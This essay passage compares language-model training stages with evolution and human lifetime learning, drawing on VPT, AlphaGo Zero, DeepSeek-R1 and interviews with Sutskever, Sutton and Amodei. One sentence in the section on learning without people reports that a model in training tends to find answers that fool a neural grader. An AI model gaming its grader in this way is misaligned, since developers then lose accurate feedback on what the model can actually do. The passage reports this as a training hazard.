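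Zador and Byrnes differ over cases where an innate tendency and learned content are hard to separate. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them, and young rats form a mental map on their first trip out of the nest. Zador describes these as innate scaffolding for later learning. Byrnes could attribute the preference for faces to the brainstem and the map to the layout of the hippocampus, so his hypothesis is hard to refute from behaviour alone. Zador's examples are also weaker evidence about people than about other animals, since, as he notes, humans may spend more time learning than any other species. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of networks that combine artificial evolution with learning, concludes that human genes evolved to provide recipes for learning general skills rather than particular tasks.

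### The argument from language

Buckman reached his mapping by listing ways in which training a network differs from human learning. Pretraining takes far more text than any person reads. Fine-tuning on a new skill can suddenly ruin an old one, whereas people's skills fade slowly. A person can learn a skill from a few examples, while gradient descent usually needs many. These differences are no longer puzzling if gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

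Natural selection and gradient descent are also linked mathematically. Under certain assumptions, selection changes the average value of a trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent calculates such a direction, while selection finds it through many births and deaths. But the same link would hold for any learner that improves by small steps, including a brain during its lifetime, so it doesn't favour Buckman's mapping over Byrnes's. Buckman himself raises two objections: large models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby.

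In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro reach a similar position from an old problem about how children learn grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they can't do the same in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children this, and Noam Chomsky argued that the speech they hear contains too little evidence for them to work out such rules (the "poverty of the stimulus" argument). He concluded that children inherit a universal grammar, which limits the kinds of language they consider. Some researchers now answer that language models master grammar without an inherited one, so children could too.

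Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think this answer compares the wrong things. They cite an estimate from ChatGPT that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text. They consider that closer to a species' history than to a childhood, so they classify training as very fast evolution. If they are right, a model's success would not be evidence either way on whether children learn their grammar or inherit it.

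Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's warning about comparing models with children is reasonable, but the amount of text doesn't show what kind of process training is, since a slow learner that studies for 2,855 years is still learning. They define evolution as blind variation and selection in a population over generations, and liken each step of gradient descent to a small mutation. But a gradient step isn't blind, because the algorithm calculates it from the model's errors, and there is normally one network rather than a population.

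*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies evolutionary theory more strictly. It treats whole lineages of models as the competitors and requires heredity, variation and selection among them. In practice, developers decide which models to build on, so this kind of evolution resembles Byrnes's research field more than a training run. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro themselves call the transformer's architecture a "digital genome", since it limits what a model can learn without fixing which language it learns. If the architecture is the genome, training is what happens to the individual that inherits it, as in Byrnes's mapping.

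Children also learn from much more than speech, including the objects, people and events around them. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* starts from Chomsky's argument, but its author later thought this wider experience was a very good objection to that argument.

Some evidence from training seems to support the comparison with childhood. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), copies of a model saved during training first represent language features found in children's brains, and later represent features found only in adults' brains. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that such parallels are correlations and don't establish a shared mechanism. Any learner might master simple features before complex ones, so the order of development is weak evidence for one mapping over the other.

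### Skills that no ancestor needed

In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, Patel put both comparisons to Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thought pretraining is an attempt to do the work of both childhood and evolution. But he said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and, while knowing much less, seems to know it more deeply. He proposed judging whether evolution is responsible for a skill by looking at how long our ancestors had needed it.

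Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit an elaborate prior for both. That could explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks he could already recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for such a prior to have evolved. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argued, they may "just have better machine learning, period". Patel observed that models already outperformed the average person at mathematics and programming. Sutskever agreed, but his claim was about how well people learn a skill, not how good they eventually become.

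Byrnes makes a similar argument from quantum mechanics. Nothing in our ancestors' surroundings resembled it, and he finds it hard to see how a learning algorithm full of special-purpose parts could have discovered it. If he and Sutskever are right, pretraining could give a model an enormous prior without supplying evolution's most important contribution.

One reply is that an old prior can help with a new skill. Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggests that innate machinery for representing hierarchies might serve language, planning and movement. It could also help with algebra, where expressions are nested inside others. Zador's point about generic wiring rules is a reason to expect such reuse. But Sutskever was arguing against a *complicated* prior, and a sufficiently general prior is hard to distinguish from a good learning algorithm. In the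 earlier regression example, the extra 1 in the Bayesian formula expresses a prior belief about slopes and is also part of the procedure for learning them.

Another reply is that people invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and the versions that survived were ones other people could learn, so code may be easy for us partly because it suits our brains. Learning it also takes longer than Sutskever's example suggests. His gifted student becomes a strong competitive programmer after 100 hours of practice, but has already had years of language and schooling. These points reduce the gap he wants to explain but probably don't remove it, since even a whole education contains far less text than a pretraining run.

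In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern questions whether the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but none outperforms backpropagation. Networks also seem to need about as much data as people do in narrow comparisons, such as those where experimenters prevent people from using what they already know. Gwern quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us".

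Gwern still thinks people generalise better overall. He speculates that this is because brains are enormous relative to the data they receive, and that networks might catch up if developers made them much larger and trained them with much bigger weight updates on small, varied data sets. Even this would support Byrnes's mapping over Karpathy's, because network size and training settings are design choices. Sutskever's test is therefore moderate evidence that evolution contributed to human learning mainly by producing a good design, though it can't show whether the advantage comes from the learning rule or from something simpler, such as scale.

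### Emotions as an inherited value function

Sutskever thought evolution might have another advantage over pretraining, which is that it gives people something like a value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game, and a teenager learning to drive can sense from the first minute how well the lesson is going. Simple forms of RL fine-tuning have no value function and score only the finished attempt.

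Sutskever connected this with a patient he had read about, who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions adjust the human value function in ways that evolution hardcoded. Emotions are fairly simple, which may be why they still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in. They also fail sometimes, as hunger does when food is plentiful.

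Text may not supply anything equivalent. People write a lot about fear, regret and pride, so a model can learn to predict when someone would feel them, but that is different from using those feelings to guide a decision. Sutskever thought pretraining might capture the human value function, though he said this wasn't obvious. The patient's case doesn't settle the matter, because an injury in adulthood can destroy learned associations as well as inherited ones.

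In *Two subsystems*, another post in his series on the brain, Byrnes places these drives in a Steering Subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and makes up less than 10% of the brain. It provides the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says it "teaches and aligns the learner from within". Byrnes expected engineers to write their own reward functions rather than copy this system, and the scoring programs used in RL fine-tuning already serve as crude reward functions. If emotions are as simple as Sutskever believes, a developer who wants to replace them needs a good idea more than a lot of computation.

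### Which observations would separate the mappings?

In a comment on his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes describes an experiment that would help answer this question. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its context window, along with hard problems that go beyond them. If the model could master the subject this way, pretraining would have produced something that learns as a person does over months of study, with no change to its weights, which would strongly favour Buckman's view. If it failed but could learn the subject through further training, lifetime learning would look more like gradient descent, as Byrnes holds.

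Byrnes predicts failure because a model computes each token with a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and he thinks there are too few layers to rebuild the whole chain for every token. A human student's brain changes along the way, so last week's concepts are already in place. One commenter replied that a model can spread the work over many tokens by writing explanations for itself and reading them back. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail, but thought that more reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it could use.

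Nobody had run the experiment when they discussed it. Models have since produced important new mathematics, but they were trained on existing mathematics, so their success doesn't answer the question. The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained without text comes closer to answering it, but picking up a language's patterns from context is much easier than mastering a chain of new concepts.

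Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose a way to test whether training gives a model something like universal grammar. If it does, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, struggle with an artificial one that breaks the rules human languages share, and judge sentences correctly even when their structure is too rare to appear in any corpus. They found informally that Google's Gemini could explain the Dutch contraction, but its training text may have included discussions of similar sentences. A clear success would show that pretraining can supply a detailed prior for language, which is half of Karpathy's comparison. The other half, that evolution supplies one to children, would still need separate evidence.

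Neuroscientists could test the biological half by recording from newborn animals. If the cortex directed useful behaviour before it had any chance to learn, even in the womb, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis.

Current evidence favours Byrnes's view of the human brain. The genome is too small to carry much knowledge, different regions of the cortex look like variations on one design, and people master subjects that played no part in human evolution. The evidence about language models is less one-sided, because pretraining has produced learning procedures that no engineer wrote. Pretraining seems to do a small part of evolution's design work while also supplying the knowledge that a person acquires growing up.

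A forecaster who accepts this can't assume that a finished pretraining run has supplied everything evolution contributed. If existing architectures and training methods are good enough, researchers have already done most of the design work. If humans have a better learning algorithm, researchers still have to find it, and neither the evolution anchor nor the lifetime anchor includes the experiments that would take.

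## Does learning from human text let a model skip evolution's search?

Karpathy told Patel that imitating internet documents was the practical substitute for evolution, which he didn't know how to run. His answer relies on an argument about where the text came from:

1. Evolution's search produced brains that learn well.
2. Those brains, and the cultures they built, produced text.
3. Predicting the text well requires a model of whatever produced it.
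4. Gradient descent on text can therefore recover useful priors without repeating the search.
5. Anything that text leaves out is either unnecessary or something a developer can add later.

If all of this is true, the evolution anchor counts computation that nobody has to do again. Copying an answer usually takes much less work than searching for it. Someone who has forgotten the four-digit code of a lock needs about 5,000 attempts on average to find it, but only one if the code is written in a notebook. But the notebook won't help with a different lock unless it also shows how its owner chooses codes. Similarly, to solve new problems, a network has to learn something from its corpus about how people find answers, as well as the answers themselves.

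### What culture adds to evolution

Human text reflects people's own search for knowledge as well as evolution's search. Unlike most animals, humans pass on part of what they learn during their lives, which the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope compares to giving each new generation better training data.

Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one.

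This treats an update in a brain and a generation of selection as equal steps, which they may not be. If each update in the brain is instead worth one bit, culture would keep about 120,000 bits per person in each generation. Natural selection adds at most a few hundred bits per generation by the estimates described earlier, so culture would still be at least 200 times faster. The one-bit figure is a guess, and people mostly learn the same things, but the margin is large.

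*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* describes human culture as a ratchet, in which people keep an improvement and the next generation builds on it. Chimpanzee cultures, by contrast, have hardly advanced. Pope thinks this growing stock of knowledge, rather than a late change in the brain, explains why humans can do so many different things. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton agreed that the brain of 10,000 years ago was "fundamentally the same machine". Algebra and antibiotics came from this accumulated knowledge, so a network that learns from text gets access to things evolution never found.

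The cultural search was large. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10^24 FLOP each, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP. That is a millionth of the evolution anchor but about 300 billion times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Few of those people wrote anything down, and much of what their brains computed was routine. Still, some of the saving from pretraining comes from human history rather than from evolution.

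In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) see this inheritance as the key to what language models are. They compare the models with writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises a vast collection of documents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues also argue that imitation would be pointless without innovation, and that a model gives access to what people have learned but lacks the abilities that let them learn it, such as acting on a changing world and revising their beliefs about it.

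An earlier paper from Gopnik's group, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), suggests using language models to find out which abilities a learner can get from culture alone. If a model can write grammatical sentences after training on human writing, imitation is enough for grammar. An ability that models persistently fail to learn may require direct contact with the world. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, restates the broader view and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

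Viewing a model as a cultural technology supports the claim that text carries the results of a long search, but casts doubt on the claim that developers can easily add the rest. The label doesn't determine what a model can do, though. Experiments on in-context learning show that a trained network can work out an unfamiliar rule from ten examples, which a library can't do. A model that learns from its own attempts at checkable problems also gets some feedback from reality, which can show that its answers are wrong.

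### What does a predictor have to learn?

A network can't reliably predict some text without doing what its author did. A network that has never seen this multiplication has to work it out to predict 39,497 after "127 × 311 =". Predicting text can even be harder than writing it. If a page gives 39,497 first and then its factors, the author only had to multiply two primes, but the network has to factor the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used products of primes to argue that a perfect predictor of human text would need abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

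Real networks are far from perfect predictors, and the training objective rewards rare skills only weakly. If one token in a thousand depended on a hard calculation, and doing it saved seven bits on that token, the average loss would fall by only 0.007 bits per token, from a total of around two. Early in training, a network can reduce its loss much more by learning to use grammar, common phrases and the topic of the page. A network can therefore predict text fairly well without any particular skill, although larger networks with more training are more likely to learn the difficult ones.

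Text also shows finished work more often than the search that led to it. A published proof rarely includes the approaches that failed, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that solutions written by people often leave out the steps of reflection and checking. An adult's writing also reveals little about the rules by which their brain learned in infancy. If evolution's most important product was a better learning rule, as Sutskever suspects, a network could predict text very well without recovering that rule.

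### Three comparisons

One way to test whether human data can replace a search is to train a system with and without that data. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) did this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard as people do, choosing an action 20 times a second.

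The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. So the researchers paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the images before and after it. The network identified key presses with about 91% accuracy, and the researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of online video. They trained a second network on the labeled video to predict a player's next action from the preceding images, much as a language model predicts the next token.

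The second network could chop down trees and make crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agents received a reward for each item they obtained along the way and practised for about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

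- An agent with random initial weights earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably, which is usually the first step.
- An agent that started from the imitation-trained network learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron.
- A third agent started from the same network after extra training on videos of the first few minutes of games. It made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people were 57%, 15% and 12%.

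*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the extra videos helped because players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools at the start of a game. An agent that imitates this early play therefore performs the actions that everything else depends on.

Reinforcement learning could also make the agents lose skills they had learned by imitation. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues penalised the agents for departing too far from their starting behaviour. Without this penalty, the third agent stopped improving after 100,000 games, probably because it forgot skills needed later in the game before it got far enough to use them.

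The comparison didn't give both kinds of agent equal computation, since pretraining the largest imitation network took nine days on 720 graphics processors. But extra computation would hardly have helped the random agent. Getting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even for a player already facing a tree. An agent that attacks with a probability of one half at each step would need about 3.7 billion years of play, on average, to do this once, whereas the 70,000 hours of video amount to eight years.

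The board game Go produced the opposite result. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from the moves of human experts and then from playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and was given only the rules. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves this search rated highly and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

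After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The score overstates the benefit of doing without human games, because the researchers had also improved the network's design. Two of their changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

Silver and colleagues made two fairer comparisons, which showed that human games helped early on but were clearly unnecessary in the end. First, they trained a network with the same architecture to predict experts' moves. It initially played better than the self-taught player and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Second, they had a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, play AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but also used human games and hand-designed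 features. Zero won 89 games to 11. During training, Zero rediscovered standard human openings in the corners of the board and later came to prefer new ones, but it was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

DeepSeek removed human data from a later stage of training. Developers often show a pretrained model many worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*. Instead, a program checked whether the model's final answers were correct and in the right format.

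For each question, the model produced 16 rollouts, and the algorithm compared each rollout's reward *r* with those of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one rollout is correct and 15 are wrong, the correct one has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one has −0.26, ignoring the reward for format. Training makes the tokens in the correct rollout more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

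R1-Zero initially scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. At that success rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, it scored 77.9%. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from demonstrations, scored 79.8%, so the demonstrations added little in mathematics. They mattered more elsewhere. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.3% for R1.

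| Task | Human data removed | Result without them | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | Videos of people playing | Almost no reward | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Go | Expert games and hand-designed features | 89 wins | 11 wins |
| AIME 2024 | Demonstrations, but not pretraining | 77.9% | 79.8% |

R1-Zero still used human data, because its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books, with a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers believe this is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. When the researchers tried the same method on two smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, did improve,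 reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally fine-tuned version. This suggests that both size and relevant pretraining matter.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment that tests more directly whether a learner can skip a search by copying its results. Without using any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples produced with R1. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size and family that learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. The smaller model benefited from the search R1 had already done. The examples were more helpful than most human writing, though, because they included R1's full reasoning, with its checks and changes of direction.

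### When can a learner manage without people?

If an attempt uses *c* units of resources and succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes about *c*/*p* units on average. Human data help by increasing *p*, so their value depends on how rarely an untrained learner succeeds and how many resources each failure uses.

Go is easy to start learning even though it has far more possible games than any computer could examine. Every game has a winner, so when a random player faces a copy of itself, one side succeeds each time. As the player improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the games informative. In Minecraft, a random player almost never earns even the first of the rewards for partial progress. The size of the search space matters less than whether a beginner can find a path through it with frequent feedback.

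Simulation also made trial and error fast in Go. AlphaGo Zero's first training run involved about 1.6 trillion simulations, assuming an average game of 200 moves. This was possible because a program can follow the rules of Go exactly, without a physical board or a human opponent. A business plan or medical treatment may take years to show whether it worked, and nobody can simulate either with the same precision.

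The learner also needs a score that it can't easily cheat. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning problems because a model in training tends to find answers that fool the grader. For tasks such as writing, where no simple program can judge quality, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. According to *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), later projects reproduced R1-Zero's approach on a smaller scale, but all of them worked on mathematics and coding, where programs can check answers. The paper tries to extend the method to other subjects.

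Most of the work people are paid for seems closer to Minecraft than to Go. It involves long sequences of actions whose consequences are hard to simulate, and an untrained agent would almost never succeed by chance. Human data can replace a search that would otherwise be hopeless. Mathematics shares features with both games, since a computer can check a formal proof quickly but random symbols almost never form an interesting one.

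### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Text is a poor record of what bodies do. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton used the example of learning to say "Paris". A teacher can say the word, but can't tell a child which muscles to move. Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, added that copying another person's mouth movements exactly would produce the wrong sound, because everyone's body is different. Javed's other example was a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. No person can demonstrate this, so the drone would have to learn much of it by flying.

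The Minecraft experiment shows that recordings can fill some of these gaps. The videos left out the players' actions, but 1,962 hours of labelled play were enough to infer the actions in 70,000 hours of unlabelled play. Baker and colleagues found that as little as 100 hours of labelled play would have been nearly as useful. This worked because the game has a small set of controls and each has a visible effect. Real movement is harder to infer from video because, for example, a recording of someone tying a knot doesn't show how hard their fingers are pressing.

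Developers can also use simulation. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said some newer self-driving companies had trained their systems mostly in simulated worlds before adjusting them for real roads. Javed replied that engineers presumably had to keep comparing the simulation with reality and correcting it. That takes a lot of human effort, but it is very different from simulating the evolution of animals with eyes and legs.

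Learning on real machines avoids the errors of a simulation but is slow. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), Sutton described a project in Beijing to build robots that can survive months of trial and error. Ordinary robots break too easily because their designers expect them to carry out instructions rather than experiment. He compared the project to a kindergarten, since children take years to learn to walk and grasp objects.

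How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. A system that proves theorems or writes software doesn't need to walk, but one meant to do most physical jobs does, and text won't give it the prior for movement that a newborn zebra has. For that system, a forecaster should add the compute needed to acquire the prior, but has no reason to add the compute needed to evolve an immune system or a worm's nervous system.

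### Is there a ceiling at the level of the demonstrators?

A learner that only copies people may never surpass them, as Silver and colleagues suggested in 2017. Their network that imitated experts is good evidence for this, because it predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but still lost to it. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise argues that human examples limit a model's performance and keep it from exploring better ways to reason.

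At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton made the broader claim that training on human data has reached its limit (Jin, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). He argued that developers have used up many of the high-quality sources and that this approach cannot produce new knowledge.

Two mathematical discoveries contradict the last part of that claim, at least if it applies to whole systems that start from human text, because no human text contained the results. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

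The mathematician Terence Tao noted in July that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A random search would have been in the same position as the random Minecraft player. Something had to direct the search towards promising candidates, most likely knowledge gained from human mathematics.

These discoveries don't show that imitation alone can go beyond its demonstrators, because frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, and researchers still disagree about how much ability it adds. Even so, pure imitation may achieve more than the word suggests, because a model can combine the knowledge of many people who never read each other's work. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to reveal connections that no individual has noticed, although they attribute this to the wealth of human perspectives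 in the data.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to discovery by AI. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI succeeds at mathematics and Go because people already know how each move changes the situation. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can determine exactly what follows from each step. A system that discovers theorems has therefore gone beyond human knowledge in a field where ideas can be checked quickly, and it might stay much closer to existing knowledge in fields where checking an idea takes years.

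*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that joining in human culture requires innovators to be able to explain their discoveries so that others can build on them. AlphaGo Zero could only show people its moves. A proof does better because people can inspect every step, though mathematicians may still have to work out why it succeeds.

### Would agents learn better from their own experience?

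Sutton wants agents to learn from their own experience rather than from human text. He told Yicai that he was disappointed with the previous eight years because the industry had turned to human data after AlphaZero showed how much a system could learn from simulated experience. In July 2026, he left Keen, a company founded by the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

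The case for this approach starts from Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No fixed set of weights can therefore be right about everything an agent will encounter, however much text it was trained on, so the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton rejects synthetic data for the same reason. A program that generates such data describes a much smaller world than the real one, and people have to decide which data are worth generating.

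This is a stronger objection to stopping after pretraining than to pretraining itself. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and Javed had no objection to developers doing as much pretraining as they like. They object to the weights no longer changing afterward. Sutton even expects future robots to start as copies of earlier robots instead of learning everything again. Such a robot would inherit a complete set of weights without evolving. This is the same shortcut Karpathy sees in pretraining, except that the weights would come from other robots' experience instead of human text.

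The evidence for learning without human data is still limited to narrow domains. In his Shanghai speech, Sutton cited AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a success for learning from experience, but it combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model. He also acknowledged to Sequoia Capital that no agent yet learns its own model of the world and then plans with it, an ability he considers essential. Javed qualified this slightly, saying that no agent does so using abstractions it discovered itself.

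Even if Sutton is right, the evolution anchor is not a better estimate. His agents would learn through one long life, using a learning algorithm designed by people, so developing them would take something closer to the lifetime anchor's computation plus the research needed to find the algorithm. Karpathy expects text to supply what evolution supplied, while Sutton expects a good enough learner to need far less of it. Evolution's full computation would be relevant only if an agent needed an elaborate inherited prior that human data couldn't provide and engineers couldn't design or train with less computation. A prior for movement is the most plausible example, and models can already learn part of that from video, simulation and robots.

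## Which stage of training corresponds to a lifetime?

An agent of the kind Sutton wants would have a lifetime in the ordinary sense, because it would keep learning for as long as it ran. But developers normally freeze a language model's weights before they release it. If pretraining takes evolution's place, the lifetime must be either RL fine-tuning, which happens before the freeze, or in-context learning, which happens after it and doesn't change the weights. Forecasters who use the lifetime anchor need to know which of these to compare it with, because the two use very different amounts of computation.

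### Amodei's spectrum and Patel's question

Discussing the analogy with Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei ordered the human processes from slow to fast: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He placed both pretraining and RL fine-tuning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He added that a model's stages don't have to match any of the human ones, and that some kinds of human learning have no counterpart in a model.

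Amodei places pretraining close to evolution because a model starts from random weights and needs trillions of tokens, while a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He thinks it is misleading to treat reinforcement learning as different in this respect. In-context learning is much quicker. A million-token context holds what a person might need days or weeks to read, and Amodei compares learning from it to a little weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job.

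Patel found part of this confusing. If the slow stages are like evolution, their inefficiency is no problem, because they only have to happen once and they produce an efficient learner. But that learner should then be able to pick up an office program on the job, as a new employee does, without special training. Instead, companies build many training environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring) to teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface.

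Amodei replied that the aim is generalisation, and that the particular skill each environment teaches matters little. He had seen broader data lead to generalisation in pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the list with a rough linear regression, which nobody had taught it to do. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden similarly, as developers move from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

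That answers the question if the broadening happens, but one developer's experience suggests it may not. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as its main insight that training should grow while staying closely matched to the work the model will do. That match would matter less if practice on one kind of task carried over to others as widely as Amodei hopes. This is weak evidence, though, because Cursor sells a coding tool and so has good reason to specialise anyway.

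### Few examples, lasting change and a say in what happens

Four features of a human life help compare the candidate stages. People learn a great deal from a few examples, retain what they learn, partly choose their own experiences, and build new skills on earlier ones.

| Feature | In-context learning | RL fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Often ten or fewer | Thousands to millions of attempts |
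| Lasting change | Ends with the context | Stays in the weights, but stops at release |
| Self-chosen experience | Some, when the model acts as an agent | Its own attempts, at tasks that developers choose |
| Skills that build on one another | Only as far as one context allows | Some evidence, with limits |

In-context learning is easily the closest match to learning within a lifetime in the number of examples it needs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through about 5.3 million rollouts in reinforcement learning, and a student who spent ten minutes on each without a break would need a century. That total makes reinforcement learning look slower than it is, because much of the improvement can come early. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post, strong gains often appear within ten training steps. For R1-Zero, ten steps meant about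 320 problems with 16 attempts at each, which is still more practice than most students get but is not on the scale of evolution.

The result reverses for lasting change. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he would not swap one for a model that forgets everything between sessions. Amodei thinks programmers rarely need a model to learn this way, since it can read a whole codebase into its context in minutes. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually good written record, and that most jobs don't have one. RL fine-tuning does change a model permanently, but it changes every copy in the same way, and nothing that happens to a particular copy afterwards adds to that change.

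A toddler chooses some of its own experiences, such as which drawer to open. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from the consequences of its own actions, which it never does in pretraining, but it doesn't choose which problems to work on. It also doesn't explore much, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, because developers first train it on examples of the behaviour they want. They do this in "mid-training", a further round of next-token prediction on material that resembles the target tasks, so that some of the model's early attempts succeed.

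### How much can one score teach?

If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader reports only success or failure, the verdict carries on average at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A verdict carries the most information, one bit, when *p*, the probability of a right answer, is one half. In Karpathy's example, three of a hundred rollouts reach the right answer, so *p* is 0.03 and each verdict carries 0.19 bits. The hundred verdicts together provide about 19 bits. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model has generated a million tokens to get those 19 bits.

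Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that late in pretraining a token still supplies about three bits. At that rate, a million tokens of text would supply three million bits, more than 100,000 times as much as the rollouts. For tasks that take an agent a million tokens per attempt, the gap is another hundred times wider. The essay notes that these figures are upper limits, and that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. It suggests that, contrary to what Amodei expects, the shortage of information will limit breadth, with models improving greatly at the tasks developers train them on and little elsewhere.

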